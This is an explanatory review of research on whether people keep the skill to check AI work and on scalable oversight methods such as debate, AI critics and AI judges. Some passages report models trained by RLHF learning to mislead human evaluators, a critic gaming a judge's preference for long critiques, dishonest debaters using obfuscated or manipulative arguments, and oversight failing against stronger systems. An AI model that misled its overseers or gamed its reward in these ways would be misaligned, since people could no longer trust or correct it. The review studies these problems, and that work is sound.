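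The four people who had the AI do their checking learned the least and took the longest. Handing over the checking may have kept them from learning, or they may have handed it over because they were already struggling. The groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Still, the group with the highest average score was two people who had let the AI write their code, so delegating the writing does not always prevent learning.

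Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complained that people were treating the study as proof that AI makes you slower and dumber. InfoQ (2026) quotes another developer, Tom Smykowski, who points out that the study is about learning things that are new to you, not about programmers in general. He is right, so the study is evidence that people fail to acquire a skill, but it cannot show that they lose one. It also covers a single session with one library, and someone who went on to use Trio at work for months might well catch up. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than their chat assistant because agents leave people even less to do, but they did not test an agent.

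*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), on GitHub Copilot, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), on coding agents, also report that people's output improved without a matching improvement in their understanding. Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that cohorts of users differ in how they practise, in a way that resembles practice with AI, but its tests do not establish AI as the cause. Of Bainbridge's claims, the claim that people fail to acquire skills now has the best support, though mostly over periods much shorter than a career.

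### Giving up sooner

A person checking an AI's work also has to be willing to keep going when the answer doesn't come quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on persistence with 1,222 people recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with each problem and its solution loaded in advance, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 12 problems, this group lost the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent in the other group, and skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent.

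A flaw in the design may have exaggerated this gap, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the AI could pass that test by copying, so more weak participants may have stayed in the AI group. For the second experiment, they gave everyone three easy problems before introducing the AI and based the exclusions on those. Among the 585 people left in the analysis, the AI group solved 71 percent of the problems and the other group 77 percent, which reduced the gap from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping, 10 percent against 7, could easily be due to chance.

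The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from a university entrance test, with 168 people in the analysis. The AI group answered 76 percent of the final questions correctly and skipped 8 percent. The others answered 89 percent correctly and skipped 1 percent.

As in Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who had asked for explanations did better than people who had asked for answers. In the second experiment, the 61 percent of the AI group who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, almost the same as the group without AI. The 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89 percent, far more than the group without AI, although both had practised in the same way. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, a difference that three easy problems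 didn't reveal. Differences in prior skill or motivation may also explain the low scores of the people who asked for answers.

These experiments don't show deskilling, because people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The AI group missed some practice, and some of its members seem to have become less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen an AI finish a task in seconds, doing it themselves feels like more work than it used to. Being less willing to try could matter a lot for checking. Freund found the xz backdoor because he kept investigating a half-second delay he could have ignored.

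The experiments gave participants little reason to persist, however. They earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, and they could skip problems without penalty. An engineer who must repair a fault has a better reason to keep looking. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

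To test whether experienced people lose a skill, researchers need to observe them at work over a longer period. The best-known attempt involves colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Some clinics now use an AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

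In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, looking only at examinations that doctors had done without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 such examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, though the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5.

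Some later papers wrongly call the study randomised, possibly because of the trial in which the four centres were taking part. In that trial, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used the AI, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from before and after the AI's introduction, and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The season, the mix of patients or some other change at the centres could have lowered the rate.

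Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, list further criticisms that other researchers have published. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. The critics have a good case, although a study of this size could miss a modest fall in the rarer advanced growths.

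Even if the fall was real, habit may explain it. Doctors who expect a machine to mark growths might look less carefully for a while when it is off, and recover quickly once they notice. They would miss more adenomas in the meantime, but would still have the ability to recognise them.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (*Endoscopy*, 2026), addresses some of these problems. It is prospective and includes doctors with different levels of experience. Experience matters because a doctor who finds few growths without AI may have lost the skill or, if a beginner, may never have had it. The trial measures the share of examinations in which the doctor finds a growth of at least 5 millimetres, which Norway's national quality registry uses as a stand-in for adenoma detection.

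Margondai and colleagues also cite evidence that earlier tools did less harm than people feared. Two reviews, one combining 79 classroom studies and the other 54, found that using calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving skills. The comparison has limits, because a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, and an AI can make that decision too. Margondai and colleagues consider this a reasonable hypothesis about why AI might be different, but one with little evidence so far.

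*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the disputed Polish one, with direct evidence that AI caused experienced clinicians to lose skills. It is still plausible that experienced people lose skills they stop using, and programmers who moved from assembly language to FORTRAN would probably have agreed.

### Twice the code, fewer comments

Checking can also decline while people keep their skills. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month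 to 44. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

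For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People commented on roughly 65 of those 310, up from 39 of the original 100, so the total amount of substantive human review grew even though its share fell. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment doubled. This looks like a shortage of time, since nothing in these figures suggests that reviewers had become less able. They also did not let AI-written changes through more easily than others. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first review to approval.

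The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence against faults that are hard to see. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. By this measure, the change that made Debian's keys predictable would have looked like a success for 20 months. Developers may never revert code that works but is hard to maintain.

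Teams often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, so He and colleagues looked at bug fixes too. They estimate that with the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, while pull requests of all kinds grew by a factor of 1.8. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. However, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. They consider this result only suggestive because they didn't know which files each change touched.

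The study covers one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it. Other companies may have smaller increases in output and less trouble reviewing that output. The study's reviewers were overloaded, which is a different problem from the one Bainbridge worried about, operators with too little to do.

### Is checking harder to keep than doing?

A 2014 study of pilots by Stephen Casner and others, cited by Margondai and colleagues, gives some reason to think so. It found that pilots used to automation largely kept the manual skills of flying but were worse at keeping track of the aircraft's situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Someone who supervises an AI needs these last three skills more than the manual ones. The large gap on Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions fits this pattern, but their participants were learning something new.

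Programmers report that with AI they get less of the practice that might keep them good at checking. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers compared their work with and without AI. They reported that with AI they less often stepped through code in a debugger, which means running a program one instruction at a time and watching what it does. They also reviewed fewer pull requests, read less documentation and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. Yet they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. If their impressions are accurate, they still fix bugs but see less of how the program works while doing so.

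Anthropic's staff raised the same concern in August 2025, when the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). More than half used Claude every day to help debug code. Most also supervised it closely, and more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. The company describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but using Claude may weaken those skills.

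One engineer explained how relying on Claude could weaken the ability to check its work. Someone who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the bug, and gradually learns how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns much less. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior colleague, and said it took experience to see what was wrong with it. Another senior engineer said they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had gained by doing the work the hard way.

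Some of their colleagues were not worried. One admitted that their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if needed. Another said that AI had helped them learn faster. A third rejected the idea of getting rusty, because it assumes that programming will one day go back to how it was before AI. That is a good answer to worries about writing code by hand, but not to worries about checking it, because a person who never writes code again may still have to decide whether to trust it.

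The interviews also show that people can end up with work they can't check even if they have lost no skill. Engineers at Anthropic increasingly take on jobs outside their own field. One backend engineer used Claude to build a complicated user interface, and said he could not have done it himself, certainly not in time. He is less able to judge that interface than the work he was trained for. Junior staff also bring fewer questions to senior colleagues. One senior engineer was sad about this but thought that the juniors got better answers and learned faster from Claude. However, those conversations also gave an experienced person a chance to notice that something was wrong.

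All of this is self-reported by employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 who volunteered. They were describing models that are now more than a year old, and they might delegate much more work to AI today.

The claim that checking suffers more than other skills is therefore the least tested of the three. A direct test would follow two groups of developers for several months, one with AI and one without. Both would then review the same AI-written programs, with known faults hidden in them, using whatever tools they liked. It would be hard to keep the second group from using AI for that long. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35 percent and then about 25 percent of participants told to work without AI for a single session used it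 anyway.

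## How much skill do scalable oversight methods still need from the human judge?

If people become worse at checking AI's work, better help might make up for it. Scalable oversight researchers assume the judge will know less than the AI. They study critiques, debates between models, and ways of breaking a large question into parts the judge can handle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate might work when an AI has written a large pull request. A second AI looks for faults and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing step by step what it does with that input. The second AI disputes one step, saying that a library call doesn't behave as the first AI claims. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation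 is for a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

The judge can settle this without reading the pull request, but has to know how to look up a version and why the version matters. The judge also depends on the second AI to find the fault.

### Ruling on a single step

This example uses *debate*, an AI training method that Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

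Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge needs to read in an ideal case. They represent a problem as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two values, 0 or 1, into one. The first debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The second, Bob, either accepts her work or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge has to read at most this many bits (zeros or ones):

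log₂(s) + 3

For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 23 bits, with 20 to identify the gate and three for the values. The judge has to know the rule for that gate (an AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1) and have a correct plan of the circuit. They don't have to know what the circuit is for.

The result assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never misreads a gate. Programs and formal proofs come fairly close to this ideal, because every step follows a fixed rule. Many other questions don't divide into such steps, but a judge can still check part of an answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), for instance, proposes a way to compare models on problems too hard for the judges, who decide only whether one specific, falsifiable claim about an answer holds.

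### A flaw that neither side can find

Debating the parts of a problem works only if the honest debater can find the faulty part. Suppose x is the product of two enormous prime numbers. A fast test shows that x is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob, the honest debater, knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find it he would have to factor x, and nobody knows how to do that quickly. If he picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones. He will most likely end up attacking a true claim, and the judge will rule for Alice.

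This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and such arguments arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments. A more skilful judge would help little, because they would rule correctly on the final claim and still pick the wrong winner.

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed as a remedy in 2025, Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of choosing one to attack. He might say 90 percent for each of the ten ranges. Alice must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Her reward depends on how large an error she exposes. Since she doesn't know where the factor is either, she will probably pick a range that contains none, where Bob's 90 percent is only 10 points too low. If she divides that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so she gains very little from an argument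 whose flaw neither of them can find.

Even when an honest Alice is right, she can win only if she has a *stable* argument, which means that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the published studies. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with a hundred steps that must all be right is much less stable, with a ρ of 100. Programs and mathematical proofs often depend on every step in this way. Alice may have to support her program with many overlapping tests instead, so that her conclusion doesn't depend on any single one.

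The main theorem in the first version of the theory was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of its authors later found and fixed the mistake. The corrected version still treats the human's answer to the last, smallest question as the truth. It takes experiments to find out whether people answer such questions reliably.

### What human judges did in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair of claims, for instance, was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only explored the idea. By design, about half the judges started out with a false belief about the general topic.

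Each judge chose a claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Other judges took part in a *consultancy*, in which a single AI argued for one claim, true or false, and answered questions. Their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

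Debate corrected some false beliefs, but it did not make the judges reliable. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, 57.6 percent accuracy is not clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement. Judges also had some sense of when they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were correct 75 percent of the time, though only 28 percent of judgments met that threshold.

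The consultancy result matters because consultancy resembles the most common way of using AI, in which someone asks a single model a question and then follows up. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which judges agreed more often with a stronger consultant and so became less accurate.

Debaters can also sway judges by how they write. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AIs argue over who was guilty in four detective stories. In most versions, the researchers had one side's speeches rewritten to be longer, use more jargon, rely on fallacies or keep returning to an early piece of information. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers had kept only rewritten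 debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect.

Only 30 percent of the judges identified which side used the manipulative style. Those judges chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. Judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent of those who relied on other things, such as motive. This may mean that it helps to know what kind of evidence settles a question, or only that the decisive clue in these stories was physical. Judges were also more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so differences between the four stories could explain this.

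Neither study recruited a separate group of experts to judge the same debates. The best evidence on how much a judge's skill matters comes from AI judges, which researchers can easily replace with stronger or weaker ones.

### Checking an objection or just repeating it

Many earlier experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argued about a text that the judge couldn't read, so a debater could win by quoting the right passage. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 without access to the sources. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, programming and logic problems and used weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant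 had to defend a randomly chosen answer.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that debate helps less when the judge can also see the text. Some of the earlier gains probably came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. They also consider it unfair to make a consultant defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen. In their own experiments, a strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the answer and agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, which could see everything, then decided whether the answer was right.

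The table compares these debates with sessions that had no critic. The score in the last column gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Correct verdicts in debates where the judge did its own checking | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 91% | 14.0 points |
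| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 100% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | 98% | 14.0 points (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | 31% | None detectable |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | 53% | None detectable |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight of the puzzles, but it benefited a great deal from the critic. A critic can name an input for which a program gives the wrong answer, and the judge can try that input without being able to write the program. The unsuccessful judges often summarised what the two sides had said instead of checking it. Their critics were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain. There were only five pairs of models, and both problems occurred in the same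 two, so Elasky and colleagues can't tell which mattered more. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further replies made no measurable difference.

If the same is true of people, a judge doesn't have to be able to do the work or find the fault, but must be able to carry out the check that an objection calls for. How much knowledge this takes depends on the objection. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give an example from CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Someone had asked ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are in the folder `/safedir`. The function's safeguard amounted to this test:

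```python
path.startswith("/safedir")
```

According to CriticGPT's critique, an attacker could get around the test with a similarly named folder or a symbolic link. Anyone who reads a little Python can confirm that the similar name works, because `/safedir-old/secret.txt` also starts with `/safedir`. To confirm that the link works, a reviewer must know that a symbolic link inside a folder can lead to a file outside it.

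McAleese and colleagues compared the AI critic with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. The critic caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the critic's critique to a human one 63 percent of the time. The human reviewers wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the Python library involved. But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. When contractors edited its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. Critics have improved since 2024, so a person with the same skills might add less now.

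### When an AI trains against its judge

A judge's blind spots do more damage when developers use the judge's verdicts to train an AI. Wen, Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this with small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with an automatic stand-in for the human ratings.

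For programming, the researchers first observed that people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After this training, the model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but people found them harder to judge. Ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests, misjudged 31 percent of the original model's programs and 46 percent of the trained model's. The trained model wrote less readable code and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

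The result was similar for questions about a long text. After one version of the training, 35 evaluators accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers, up from 41 percent. They had only three minutes per question, and more time would probably have helped. The programming reward was only an imitation of human approval. But regardless of these details, training removes the errors that a judge notices and leaves the rest.

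Debate might help by giving the judge a critic that improves along with the model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind by training a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its solutions. When the weaker model was judging, the researchers used the right answers only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the judge soon approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's best score was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, while training on the right answers gave 77.3 percent. The critic raised the best score only slightly, but keeping the judge accurate for longer is valuable because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

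The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early experiments, it won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, though a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a difficult objection. Somebody has to notice when a critic is winning for the wrong reasons, which is harder when nobody knows the right answers.

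### How far behind can the judge be?

*Sandwiching* experiments test whether non-experts can get expert-level results from a model. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the non-experts but less reliable than the experts. The non-experts work with the model, and the experts only score the results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

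For this to work, the non-experts have to ask useful questions, notice when the model's answers are inconsistent, and sometimes disbelieve it. Experts are also necessary, because researchers use their answers to check whether the non-experts succeeded. Once a model surpasses every expert on a task, researchers can run the experiment on that task only if they have another way to find the right answer.

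To study larger gaps, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, replaced people with AI models and used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer 400 Elo points behind wins about one game in 11. But a model's skill at one task may differ from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues measured how the two are related in four games. On three of the four sets of debate questions, more capable judges won more often, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth, neither the judge's ability nor the debater's made much difference.

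They then considered a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. For a system 400 points ahead in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate and 10.0 percent of the time in a game about finding hidden backdoors in code. The chance falls further for stronger systems. A chain fails if any link fails, so two steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time both succeed only 64 percent of the time. The exact figures depend on simplified games and 2025 models. The finding that debate works better with a better judge is more reliable, and it suggests that debate reduces the skill a judge needs but that the judge's skill still matters.

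### Could AI keep the skill instead?

The skilled judge can be a model, and insisting on a person could make verdicts worse. A trained model doesn't lose skill through disuse, developers can run thousands of copies, and it may handle more Python libraries than any contractor. CriticGPT identified hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless". In 2026, AI audits showed that PHP's memory-limit fault was dangerous, which experts hadn't been able to agree on. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 chose the right claim 85 percent of the time before reading any debate, far more often than people did after reading one.

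People also trust machines to check machines in other fields. Few users of a compiler validator follow its solver's reasoning, and proof checkers play a similar role in mathematics. But these tools apply fixed rules that people can examine, whereas an AI reviewer makes judgments, and nobody can say in advance which ones it will get wrong. A second AI reviewer makes up for this only if its mistakes differ from the first one's.

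Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. Suppose each answers 90 percent of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81 percent of the questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results would match on 82 percent. An older measure that the researchers started from compares the actual overlap with this expected one:

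(actual − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models are right or wrong together on 91 percent of questions, the result is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Unrelated mistakes would give 0, and a complete overlap would give 1. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer a model chose and how confident it was.

They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after they controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more similar among accurate models and among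 models from the same developer.

Shared mistakes make a panel of AI judges less informative than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts this to an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

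The ten judges were therefore worth about three and a half independent ones, and the most accurate judges overlapped even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, which by the same formula makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Using a different type of AI may not solve the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model.

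People also tend to make similar mistakes to one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and the 0.21 for the ten AI judges falls within that range. Four human reviewers all missed the deleted security check in Google's Native Client. Human judges therefore can't be assumed to be independent of each other, but they may still be useful alongside AI if their mistakes differ from the models'. The teams of contractors and CriticGPT fit this idea, since the contractors removed some of the imaginary bugs. But when Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two AI models, accuracy rose only from 54 to 57 percent, which could easily be chance.

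Variety among the AI judges seems to help. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of a model true beliefs about a topic and others false ones, then let them discuss a debate. Judges in the minority often gave in, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of seven different judges drawn from several models, minority judges were more likely to change their minds when they were wrong, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Adding more copies of the same model made no significant difference.

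### Who checks the AI judge?

Someone has to check whether AI judges deserve trust, and agreement among them isn't enough to show it, because they can make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that the best way to combine the judges' votes depends on the pattern of errors they share. They recommend choosing the method with trusted examples, whose correct verdicts are already known. Researchers often get such examples by asking people.

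*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with human labels on 200 answers, 100 chosen from those the judge called safe and 100 from those it called unsafe. The judge agreed with people on 93 percent of them, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had passed an answer that people considered unsafe. Someone using this judge to filter out harmful answers would therefore have let through 13 among the 100 it called safe, and could not have learned this from the judge's verdicts alone.

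Harder material requires more qualified human judges, and even they may not give a clear answer. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The AI judge agreed with 68 percent of their verdicts, but with so few pairs the true figure could be as low as 54 percent, little better than chance, or as high as 80 percent. The disagreements could also mean that the people were wrong or that the reports were equally good.

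Specialists can correct an AI judge as well as evaluate it. Psychologists corrected *aipsy-judge* (2026), a model that judges how safely chatbots handle psychological problems. Its developers warn against simply averaging several AI judges, because in their field the judges disagree in a pattern that the average can hide.

The number of trusted examples needed also grows as AI judges improve. If a judge makes a serious mistake once in a thousand verdicts, there is about an 82 percent chance that a random sample of 200 will contain none of those mistakes. Random checking would take thousands of labels, and the rare mistakes are likely to be in cases that an ordinary reviewer finds difficult.

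Planting errors makes it easier to get known answers. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into working code and describe it, so everyone knew what a good critique should mention. The contractors had to understand the code well enough to break it, but they didn't have to find a bug someone else had hidden. But people can plant only the kinds of fault they can think of. McAleese and colleagues also found that planted bugs were more serious on average than ChatGPT's own mistakes and harder for people to spot.

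AI could plant the errors too, and another AI could label the examples. But eventually a verdict has to be based on something other than an AI's opinion, such as a test result, a formal proof, an experiment or a person who can work out the answer independently. Programming and mathematics often allow a test or a proof, but judging a research plan or a psychologically delicate conversation usually depends on such a person.

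## How have rarely used skills been kept alive on purpose?

Long before AI could write programs, airlines, navies and weapons laboratories had to decide which human skills to keep. Their machines rarely failed, but when they did, someone had to be able to notice the wrong answer or take over.

### Airline pilots without their computers

On a modern airliner, the autopilot steers, a flight management computer follows the route the pilots entered before departure, and another system warns them when an instrument fails. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what 16 airline pilots could do without this help in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer.

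The 16 pilots' hand-flying held up well. Only two of them practised without both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer, yet the group made few serious errors while descending to the runway. Their speed control slipped mainly when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, a hectic part of a flight.

The pilots had much more trouble with navigation. They had to use radio beacons, which meant consulting a chart, working out where the aircraft was and resetting the equipment at each stage. They had all learned this in training but no longer practised it. Nearly all remembered how to operate the equipment, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four never set the final course printed on the chart, three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

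Casner and colleagues also switched off the failure warnings and made the pilot's altimeter lag behind the aircraft's true height. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never compared the reading with the cockpit's other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned height. In another test, every airspeed reading was wrong, and 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times. Like the Fedora programmers who saw Valgrind's warnings about xz, many of these pilots noticed a problem but didn't investigate far enough.

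Nobody had tested these pilots before they got used to automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Diagnosing a strange failure may just be harder than steering. But Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to a set standard and retested them after four months without flying. Those pilots had also kept their hand-eye skills and lost much of their ability to remember procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations.

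Practice didn't always help. Pilots who said they rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training handled the failures no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, and differences in attention accounted for about 30 percent of the variation. Casner and colleagues think pilots might keep their skills by actively following what the computer does, but they doubt that people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge had the same doubt about plant operators.

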